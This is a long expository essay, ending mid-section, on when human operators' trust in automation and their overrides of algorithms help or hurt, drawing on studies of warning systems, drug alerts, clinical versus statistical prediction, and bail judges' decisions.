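In a 1994 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated plant and could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Participants tended to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the controller. An operator can therefore judge the machine almost perfectly and still override it needlessly because she overestimates herself. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and she estimates 78%. She is right 70% of the time but believes she is right 85% of the time. She will take over and lose ten percentage points of accuracy, and training on the machine's reliability would not help her.

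Lee and See describe several signs that people misjudge themselves in this way. In one experiment, the automation's performance was based on people's own and was exactly as good, yet they had more confidence in themselves. Students were more self-confident than professional pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation. Errors by a navigation aid put drivers off more in a city they knew. The drivers may have been right, since they had a good alternative to the aid, but the students probably were not.

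More recent work suggests that trust relative to self-confidence predicts automation use better than trust alone. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations from published studies between people's stated trust in automation and how much they used or followed it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. In Patton's own experiments, which included a simulated warehouse and a task of identifying hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

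*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a similar gap among 17 US military aviators. They completed four sessions of a simulated flying task with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general attitude to technology nor their trust in this system predicted whether they used it. They accepted the system's prompts to switch on automation more often when their workload was higher, and those who used it more scored better. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust.

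These correlations compare different people, and changes in one person's trust may matter more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A questionnaire about trust is still a poor way to predict who will override a machine. An assessor would learn more by also asking the operator how well she thinks she would do by hand and comparing her answer with her results.

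### Why most warnings of a rare danger are false

False alarms are a common reason for distrust, and even a good warning system produces many of them when the danger is rare. Suppose a system catches 95% of dangers and gives a false warning in 5% of safe cases, and that there is danger in one case in 1,000. In 100,000 cases the results would be:

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
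| Warning | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Silence | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are true, or

95 / 5,090 ≈ 1.9%.

A warning system described as "95% accurate" can still give mostly false warnings. Buyers and new operators may expect most warnings to be true, and after a week of false ones an operator may conclude that the system is broken, although it is working as specified.

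Even if the system caught all 100 dangers, the share of true warnings would rise only to 2.0%. To make half of the warnings true, an engineer would have to cut false warnings from 5% of safe cases to about 0.1%. The alternative is to use the system only where danger is more common. If one case in 20 were dangerous, half of its warnings would be true.

A warning that is right 2% of the time can still be worth having, because danger is about 19 times as likely as usual when the warning is given. An operator who can only obey or ignore it should obey if missing a danger would be more than about 54 times as bad as responding to a false warning (5,090 / 95). Such a warning would justify looking out of the window, but might not justify stopping a production line for an hour.

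An operator can often make a quick check before acting on a warning. If the check is as accurate as the system and its errors are independent of the system's, it would confirm about 90 of the true warnings and 250 of the false ones. About 27% of the confirmed warnings would then be true. An operator who dismissed all 5,090 warnings without checking would be right 98% of the time but would miss every danger the system had caught.

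### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

A warning system informs the operator even when it is silent, because silence implies that nothing is wrong. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting the silence "reliance". In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance. In the example above, silence is wrong only about once in 19,000 cases, so an operator who is tired of the alarms still has good reason to trust the system when it is quiet.

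People do not fully separate complying with an alert when it sounds from relying on it when it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. One group had no alert, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert never missed a failure but gave a false alarm in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The last group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

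The students with frequent false alarms responded to 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. Their alert never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. Yet even in trials where the alert was silent and nothing was wrong, they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect alert, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. For students whose alert missed failures, the misses seemed to reduce only their trust that silence meant nothing was wrong.

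The false alarms also made students worse at telling a real failure from a normal reading than students who had no alert. On a standard measure of this ability, where higher is better, students who got false alarms scored 2.04, compared with 3.03 for those with no alert and 2.61 for those whose alert missed failures. Each group had only eight students, and one student was dropped from the analysis, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance, though less than they reduce reliance.

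Failures were so common in the students' task that 40 of the 72 alarms they heard (56%) were true. When an operator watches for a danger that occurs once in 1,000 cases, only one in 50 alarms might be true. She has more reason than the students had to doubt an alarm, but like them, she has no reason to doubt the system when no alarm sounds.

### Hospital drug alerts

Many hospitals have software that warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact. Prescribers override most of these alerts, according to *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a review and meta-analysis. Override rates ranged from 55% to 98% in studies from Asia, Europe and the United States.

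At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, or 92%. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, also counted the reasons doctors gave. The most common was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27%). So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor went ahead with the prescription but claimed to be following the advice. If all those claims were true, doctors rejected the advice in about 37% of alerts, not 92%. But some may have just picked the first reason on the menu, and the only way to find out is to check whether they monitored the patient.

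Doctors don't override alerts at such rates everywhere. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, another study from Saudi Arabia, examined 46,212 medication alerts and found that doctors overrode 22% in the emergency department, 26% on the wards and 29% in outpatient clinics. The alerts included warnings about excessive doses as well as interactions, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in Medina.

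Even when the override rate is low, most overrides can be wrong. MedGuard, a prescribing system tested on 52,654 outpatient prescriptions, issued 1,409 alerts. Doctors overrode 545 of them (39%), but reviewers who checked the prescriptions against standard references judged only about 2% of the overrides appropriate. MedGuard gave few false alarms, so a doctor who dismissed an alert was usually dismissing a good one. In a system with mostly false alarms, a doctor could override 90% of alerts and be right nearly every time. The MedGuard reviewers, however, may not have known everything the doctor knew about the patient.

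A patient's prior experience with a drug is an example of such knowledge. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. They also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the patients who were slowest to clear the drugs (30% against 39%). They clearly weren't dismissing alerts at random. But having taken a painkiller safely for a week is weak evidence that it is safe to take for a year, so some of those overrides may have been mistakes.

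Hospitals usually blame high override rates on "alert fatigue". Ray and Wilson (2026), in a review of earlier reviews, define this as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant, and note that the criteria for identifying it are poor. A doctor is right to dismiss an irrelevant alert, but wrong to dismiss a relevant one because it is the fortieth that day. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, which can lead doctors to dismiss relevant alerts too. It proposes using records of drugs the patient has already tolerated to identify false allergy alerts.

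It is also unclear how much harm needless overrides do. Researchers have linked prescribing software to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors. But *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients as unproven. A hospital that wants doctors to override fewer alerts should first find out which alerts prevent harm.

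### Seeing an algorithm err

Even without constant false alarms, people may lose trust in a machine after seeing it make a few mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Participants then chose whether to stake their reward on the algorithm's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" to mean a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better.

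People may distrust an algorithm partly because they compare it with the wrong standard. Behavioral Scientist describes a later working paper by Dietvorst in which participants would earn a bonus if their forecasts were accurate enough. When he asked what it would take for them to switch from their own judgment to the algorithm, they tended to compare its accuracy with the bonus threshold rather than with their own weaker record. They could therefore reject an algorithm that missed the threshold half the time, even if they missed it more often themselves. When the algorithm was the default and he asked what it would take to switch away from it, they used it more and did better.

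*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, seems to contradict this. Participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph or the popularity of a song, then received advice and could revise their estimates. They gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm's estimate was their own. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

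The two results are compatible because the participants were in different positions. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and had to either commit to it or reject it, while Logg's had usually seen no failures and could accept some of the advice while keeping the final say. Chugunova and Sele propose sorting such experiments by who has the authority to decide. On this account, an operator would be most inclined to override needlessly if she is an expert, has seen the machine err and is comparing it with herself. Many people who can override automated systems in practice fit that description.

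People also seem readier to accept machines for work they regard as analytical than for work they regard as social. Chugunova and Sele describe a field experiment in which chatbots made sales calls for financial services and sold about as much as experienced salespeople. When the company told customers beforehand that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. These customers had seen no errors, so they were objecting to the machine itself.

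Another difference is effort, which may explain why the testers of Anthropic's programming agent and the participants in *When Thinking Pays Off* accepted so much from current AI systems. People who have to read and understand a command before they can object to it will often approve it, whatever they think of AI. Algorithm aversion may persist even so, since a person can distrust a system in general and still approve most of what it does.

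### Learning from one-sided feedback

Needless distrust can persist because an operator who overrides a machine often never finds out whether the machine was right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model this problem mathematically. Their decision maker supervises a machine through a long series of important decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She tries to make the best choice each time and learns about the machine as she goes.

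In the model, *b* is the probability that the decision maker assigns to the machine being better than she is. She updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Each outcome she sees raises or lowers

log(*b* / (1 − *b*)),

and if enough evidence accumulates in one direction, she becomes practically certain. But a biopsy is the only way to learn whether the tissue was cancerous. If she decides against one, she has no result and learns nothing about the machine. Her opinion of the machine affects her decisions, and her decisions affect what she can learn about it.

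This can mislead her. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a doctor and a machine disagree about 80 patients, and she follows her own judgment every time.

| Disagreement | Patients | Patients with cancer | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends a biopsy, doctor decides against it | 60 | 40 | Nothing |
| Machine recommends no biopsy, doctor performs one | 20 | 12 | The result |

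The machine was right about 40 patients in the first row and 8 in the second, which is 48 out of 80, or 60%. The 40 in the first row have cancer but have gone without a biopsy. The doctor sees results only for the second row, where the machine was right about 8 out of 20, or 40%. If she goes by those results, she will conclude that her judgment is better and keep overriding the machine.

The decision maker in the model is more careful than this doctor, because she considers how she got her evidence. Even so, she may never learn whether she or the machine is better. *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a summary issued by the researchers' business school, stresses that people can therefore override a machine systematically without any inherent mistrust of it. This makes it risky to infer algorithm aversion from a record of overrides. For the same reason, telling the operator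 to be more open-minded won't help much if she still gets no results from the cases where she overrode the machine.

In real hospitals, the feedback is usually late rather than absent. Some of the 40 patients will return with symptoms, perhaps to another doctor, who has no reason to tell the first. Gurkan recommends that people consider a machine's advice continually, not selectively. A doctor can't perform biopsies she thinks are unnecessary just to test the software, but her hospital can trace the patients she didn't biopsy and tell her what happened to them.

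### When distrust is reasonable

Some distrust is justified even when the machine has a better average record than the operator, because the average may hide a limit. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, so its past performance didn't show what it would do when that sensor failed. An operator who doesn't know which conditions the manufacturer tested a machine in has good reason to be cautious when conditions are unusual, but less reason to override it on an ordinary day.

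A past failure is a reason to distrust automation as long as the cause remains. Lee and See distinguish temporary failures, such as a fault that a technician repairs, from lasting ones, such as a software defect. An operator who saw a machine fail and hasn't been told about its repair is right to distrust it. If she knows about the repair, has since seen the machine work for a year and still overrides it, she is probably doing so needlessly.

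A clinician may have information that the machine lacks, such as that the patient took the same drug last year without harm. When such a fact is rare and decisive, psychologists call it a broken-leg case, after the example of a man who regularly goes to the cinema but won't go tonight because he has broken his leg. But almost any detail can feel decisive to someone who already doubts the machine, which can lead to needless overrides.

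Operators may also override automation because they fear being blamed for its mistakes, even if they think it is accurate. Lee and See report an experiment in which people could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. Their trust in the partner was more closely related to whether they delegated when the partner was a machine, possibly because people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all of it when they work with a machine. If a nurse would lose her licence for following a wrong recommendation but not for making the same mistake herself, it is rational for her to override a machine she believes is slightly better than she is. The patient still gets the worse decision, and only her employer or regulator can change the incentive.

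To tell reasonable distrust from needless distrust, an assessor can ask the operator when and why she overrides the machine. If she says it misreads the gauge when the pipe is cold, an engineer can check that, and if she is right, the machine needs fixing. If she says only that she has never liked it, she may have forgotten a good reason, so the assessor would have to look at the cases she overrode and find out how they ended.

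## Working out when an expert's override improves the result

An assessor who knows how an operator's overrides turned out can use simple arithmetic to work out whether they helped. An expert's override improves the result only if she can tell when the machine is wrong. Psychologists began collecting evidence on this by comparing experts with simple formulas, long before most of today's automated systems existed.

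### Meehl's question

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to make a prediction from a set of facts about a person. An expert can weigh the facts in her head, which he called clinical prediction, or a clerk can put them into a formula or table, which he called statistical prediction. He found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. The extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that Meehl was cautious about this result, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the experts were.

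*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the standard summary of later work. Across studies of health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6–16%. An earlier paper from the same project, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), counted 64 studies in favour of the formula, 64 rough ties and 8 in favour of the expert. The 8 had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify a field in which experts are reliably better. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. A separate review of mental health predictions (Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues,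 2006) found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in its strictest sample.

The formulas were often crude. *Statistical Prediction Versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes interviewers in Pennsylvania who rated prisoners for parole. None of their ratings predicted how the parolees behaved over the next year, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

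Dawes and colleagues explain such results by dividing an expert's judgments into three parts: what a simple weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, random inconsistency, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition. Only the weighted sum is related to actual outcomes, and a formula can calculate it without the inconsistency.

These comparisons don't settle whether overrides help, because most of the experts worked without seeing the formula's answer. Overrides could still help even where the expert and the formula tied, since the two can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. But the few early studies in which experts did see the answer were discouraging. In one that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Pollock quotes Meehl's finding that counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference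 was of borderline significance. In another study, researchers correctly told people that, of the baseball players considered for an annual award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Both groups got fewer than 70% right, and people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula predicts that a regular cinema-goer will go to the cinema, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A statistician could hardly have included broken legs in the formula, because very few people in the data would have had one.

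Meehl warned that people see too many cases that seem to justify an override. An episode at the University of Oregon illustrates this. Dawes had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the psychology department's admissions committee rejected, and none of those it accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off. He then secretly forwarded any applicant below it who seemed to have a strength that grades and scores didn't reflect.

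His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to admit. Each applicant's strength was matched by a comparable strength in someone above the cut-off. The strengths were real, but they didn't outweigh everything else, so they weren't broken legs. This tested what the committee wanted, so it doesn't show which applicants would have become good psychologists.

### The break-even rule

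Some professionals reply that they use both methods, so there is no need to choose. Grove and Meehl answer that when the two disagree about a particular person, someone has to choose. For a yes-or-no decision, the consequences of that choice are easy to work out. Reversing a wrong decision makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong. If an operator makes *n* overrides and the machine was wrong in a share *q* of them, the number of right decisions changes by

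*nq* − *n*(1 − *q*) = *n*(2*q* − 1).

If both kinds of error cost the same, her overrides therefore help only when *q*, the override precision, is above 50%.

The machine's accuracy determines how hard it is to reach 50%, even though it doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and the operator reverses 200 of them at random. If the machine is right 75% of the time, she corrects 50 errors and creates 150, so accuracy falls to 65%.

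| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors created | Accuracy after 200 random overrides | Error rate needed to break even, compared with the average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 120 | 56% | 1.25 times |
| 75% | 50 | 150 | 65% | 2 times |
| 95% | 10 | 190 | 77% | 10 times |
| 99% | 2 | 198 | 79.4% | 50 times |

Nobody overrides at random, but the last column shows how much skill an expert needs. If a machine is right 95% of the time, she must find cases where it is ten times as likely to be wrong as on average just to avoid making the results worse. Improving the machine makes this harder, so an expert whose overrides helped with the old version may make results worse with the new one.

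An operator who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the result, but only by choosing carefully when to override it. An example in Behavioral Scientist has an algorithm that is right 75% of the time and a person who is right 65% of the time. Whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the person overrode the algorithm at every disagreement, accuracy would fall to 65%, because every final decision would match her own. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 42.5% of cases, and she is right in about 38% of those. To improve on the algorithm, she has to limit her overrides to a subset of disagreements in which she is right more than half the time.

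An expert's overrides can also improve the result overall even when one kind of override makes it worse. Suppose a doctor makes 100 overrides based on test results the machine lacks, and their precision is 70%. She makes another 100 based on general impressions, and their precision is 40%. Her overall precision is 55%, and she adds a net 20 right decisions. If she dropped the overrides based on impressions, she would add a net 40.

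The 50% rule is too lenient when there are more than two possible answers. A caseworker who moves a claimant out of the wrong category may put him into another wrong one. Her overrides help only if they correct wrong answers more often than they overturn right ones.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

In many decisions, one error is much worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is wrong in this case, given everything the operator knows. She should override when

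*p* × (cost of leaving a wrong decision) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of reversing a right one).

Suppose software recommends sending home a patient with chest pain. With invented costs, sending home someone who is having a heart attack is 20 times as bad as keeping a healthy person overnight. The doctor should keep the patient if 20*p* > 1 − *p*, which means

*p* > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%.

If she keeps 100 patients whom the software would have sent home, and 6 of them are having heart attacks, she prevents 120 units of harm and causes 94. If only 4 were having heart attacks, she would prevent 80 and cause 96. A precision of about 5% is therefore enough. A hospital that criticised her because 94 of her 100 overrides were unnecessary would be discouraging good decisions.

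She still has to choose her patients with some skill. If 1% of the people the software sends home are having heart attacks, she has to pick a group in which nearly 5% are.

If she overrides in the other direction, sending home a patient the software recommends keeping, a wrong override does more harm than wrongly following the software, so she needs to be more than 95% sure that the software is wrong. An auditor should therefore calculate precision separately for each direction. An overall precision of 30% could combine many sensible decisions to keep patients with a few disastrous decisions to send them home.

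### What private information adds

An operator is most likely to beat these thresholds when she has information that the machine lacks. Dawes and colleagues found a few medical studies in which doctors did better than a formula, and in those studies the doctors had seen the patients. In one, a specialist who had taken a history and examined the patient made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiology and long-term health. But a later version, APACHE-III, was better than such specialists at predicting whether intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital.

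Designers can often give the machine the operator's information. Behavioral Scientist argues that anyone who could systematically predict when an algorithm is wrong could use that knowledge to improve it. This holds for facts that recur, such as a symptom doctors see every week, but a broken leg may be too rare for anyone to record in advance.

Kuncel (2013) notes that people are generally better at gathering information than at combining it. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then untreatable, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had little relation to how long patients lived. A formula that combined the pathologists' own ratings of the nine features predicted survival modestly well, so they had seen something useful in the slides but had not captured it in their overall ratings.

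In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) find that people tend to make the mistake of averaging an algorithm's prediction with their own using the same weights, whether or not they have information about the case that the algorithm lacks.

For example, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 hats, while the manager expects 140 of each. She knows that a school has just ordered 40 extra umbrellas, but she has only a vague feeling about the hats. If she always averages the two forecasts, she will predict 120 of each. She should instead predict 140 umbrellas, because the algorithm's data didn't include the school's order, and 100 hats, because she has no extra information about them. Averaging gives the algorithm too much weight for umbrellas and too little for hats.

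In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Averaging with constant weights raised prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which factors the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it combined them. In a third, steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the prediction cut error by 34%.

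The wording of the question may therefore matter. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking the expert how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for her own forecast. The manager would answer "40" for umbrellas and "0" for hats. In the paper's mathematical model, this helps because people make random errors when they forecast, and asking only for the adjustment keeps more of those errors out of the result.

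Operators can also mistake information the system already has for information only they have. Suppose a formula puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 30%, partly because he has six convictions, and recommends release. An official thinks the convictions should triple the odds, from 30:70 to 90:70. That would make the risk about 56%, so she overrides the recommendation. But the 30% estimate already accounted for the convictions, so the risk is still 30%.

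Researchers call it correlation neglect when people don't allow for the overlap between an AI's information and their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model it in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, where the value of AI advice depends partly on what it adds to what the person already knows. Radiologists made this mistake, according to a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own.

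Even an operator who avoids double counting has to estimate *p*, and she may be too sure of herself. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that people made too little use of AI predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they underrated the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. This fits the break-even rule, because a person needs the least extra information to get above 50% in the uncertain cases. The policy would miss a broken leg, though, because a formula that has no data on the leg will be confident.

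### Where the rule is hard to apply

The rule assumes that someone can eventually say whether the machine was wrong. People may never agree on that for an essay mark or a judgment about who most deserves help. An assessor can ask several experts to judge the cases without telling them which answer came from the machine, but this only measures agreement with those experts.

The experts who made the original decisions should not also judge whether those decisions were right. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists predicted which patients would improve, and a staff meeting later decided who had. Grove and Meehl suspect that the predictions influenced the verdicts, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. A simple scale still predicted outcomes much more accurately. Among patients who had gone into remission, for example, the scale's predictions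 were correct for about 90% and the psychiatrists' for about 52%.

Other decisions have a clear outcome, but only for some of the cases. The Pennsylvania parole board granted parole in 84.7% of 743 cases. Nobody could observe how the roughly 114 prisoners it refused would have behaved if released.

Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether overrides help. Suppose an official overrides a formula 100 times. She releases 60 prisoners whom the formula would have held, and 36 of them don't reoffend. She holds 40 whom it would have released, so we can't observe whether they would have reoffended. Her precision is at least 36%, if none of those 40 would have reoffended, and at most 76%, if all of them would have. Because that range includes 50%, we can't tell from her record whether she improved the results. Publishing only the 60% success rate among those she released would be misleading.

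A machine's past accuracy is also a poor guide once conditions have changed. Behavioral Scientist points out that algorithms have mostly beaten people at regular decisions in a fairly constant environment. If a rival shop opens next door, a sales forecast based on last year's data may be too high for every product, and a manager who overrode it badly last year may now be right to override it nearly every time. But her experience also comes from the old conditions, so she may misjudge the size of the change. She can write down which way she expects the forecast to err, then check the next 20 results. If she is right, an engineer should correct or suspend the forecast so she doesn't have to override it product by product.

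Finally, some decisions have to meet requirements besides accuracy. An official who refuses a benefit may have to give the claimant a reason that the law accepts. If a formula relies on a factor the law forbids, she must not follow it, however accurate it is.

This duty doesn't always favour human judgment. The Oregon psychology department later gave potential applicants its screening formula, the cut-off score and the chance of admission at various scores above it. The professors thought this was more honest, though some people called it dehumanising. An official who overrides a formula on a hunch she can't explain gives the claimant less to challenge than a published formula would, even if her hunches are right 60% of the time.

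## What records of experts' overrides show

To find out whether experts' overrides improved results, a researcher has to compare those results with what would have happened if the machine had decided alone. Many studies instead test whether experts do better with a machine's advice than without it, which is easier. But a doctor can benefit from the advice overall and still lose some of that benefit when she rejects it. The studies below, from courts, child protection, medicine and business, include both kinds, and their findings are mixed.

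### Bail judges

The most detailed record comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the American East Coast between October 2016 and March 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants before trial and to limit misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

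A points system based on age, criminal record and current charges gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6. It recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for risk of new crime. Judges could override its recommendations for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the system recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A strict judge may see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer doubtful cases. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This removes the effect of her strictness, so the comparison measures only how well she chose whom to release.

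As with the prisoners whom the Pennsylvania board refused parole, nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, including those the algorithm would have released. Depending on how many of them would have behaved well, from none to all, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

To narrow this range, the researchers used the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Their method has four steps:

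1. Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score. Because of the random assignment, each judge saw a similar mix of them.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had released the whole group.
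4. Repeat this for other risk scores, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

The method depends on extending the line correctly. This is safer for defendants with low scores, because there was usually at least one judge who released all of them.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

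The overall figures also suggest that the judges detained the wrong people. They released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those, or 13.2 people, went on to commit misconduct. If they had released all 100, the estimate is 14.7. The 17 they detained would therefore have added only 1.5, which is a rate of

1.5 / 17 ≈ 9%.

The 9% is a rough estimate, because the 14.7 has a standard error of one point, and each one-point change in it shifts the 9% by about six percentage points. But even if the true value were one point more favourable to the judges, the people they detained would have been no riskier than the people they released.

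### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To see what made them different, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and did not differ measurably in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or legal training. Only a background in law enforcement predicted a judge's group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

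The stronger and weaker judges treated the facts behind the risk score similarly but used the rest of the file differently. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings that court staff added. They also set cash bail more often. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

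These comparisons are less precise than they sound. The researchers put a judge in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so the stronger group includes some judges who probably did slightly worse too. They could not classify judges more sharply because each one had too few cases. On average, a judge released about 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate of 15%, chance alone gives her rate a standard error of

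√(0.15 × 0.85 / 500) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The average shortfall of 2.4 points is therefore hard to detect in a single judge. But the differences between judges are not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence, so they don't seem to depend on judging performance by total misconduct. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

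Public pressure doesn't seem to improve overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct rates changed little.

### Sentencing

Bail is a good subject for studying overrides because the law gives the judge a single goal. Sentencing has several, such as punishing the offender and protecting the public, so it is harder to say whether an override was a mistake.

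*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluates what happened when courts adopted risk assessments for sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response, but they also systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests they had other objectives. There was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

On those two outcomes, the judges' discretion seems to have cancelled much of the assessments' potential benefit. That doesn't necessarily mean the judges misjudged the risk. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a lighter sentence because of his age, and more accurate scores would not change her decision. The study also evaluates the adoption of the assessments as a whole, so it can't show which overrides were beneficial or harmful.

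### Child protection workers and a faulty score

Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home is high enough, the system marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

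After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had put wrong data into some of the scores, such as a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. The researchers compared the score workers saw with the one the same model would have produced from correct data.

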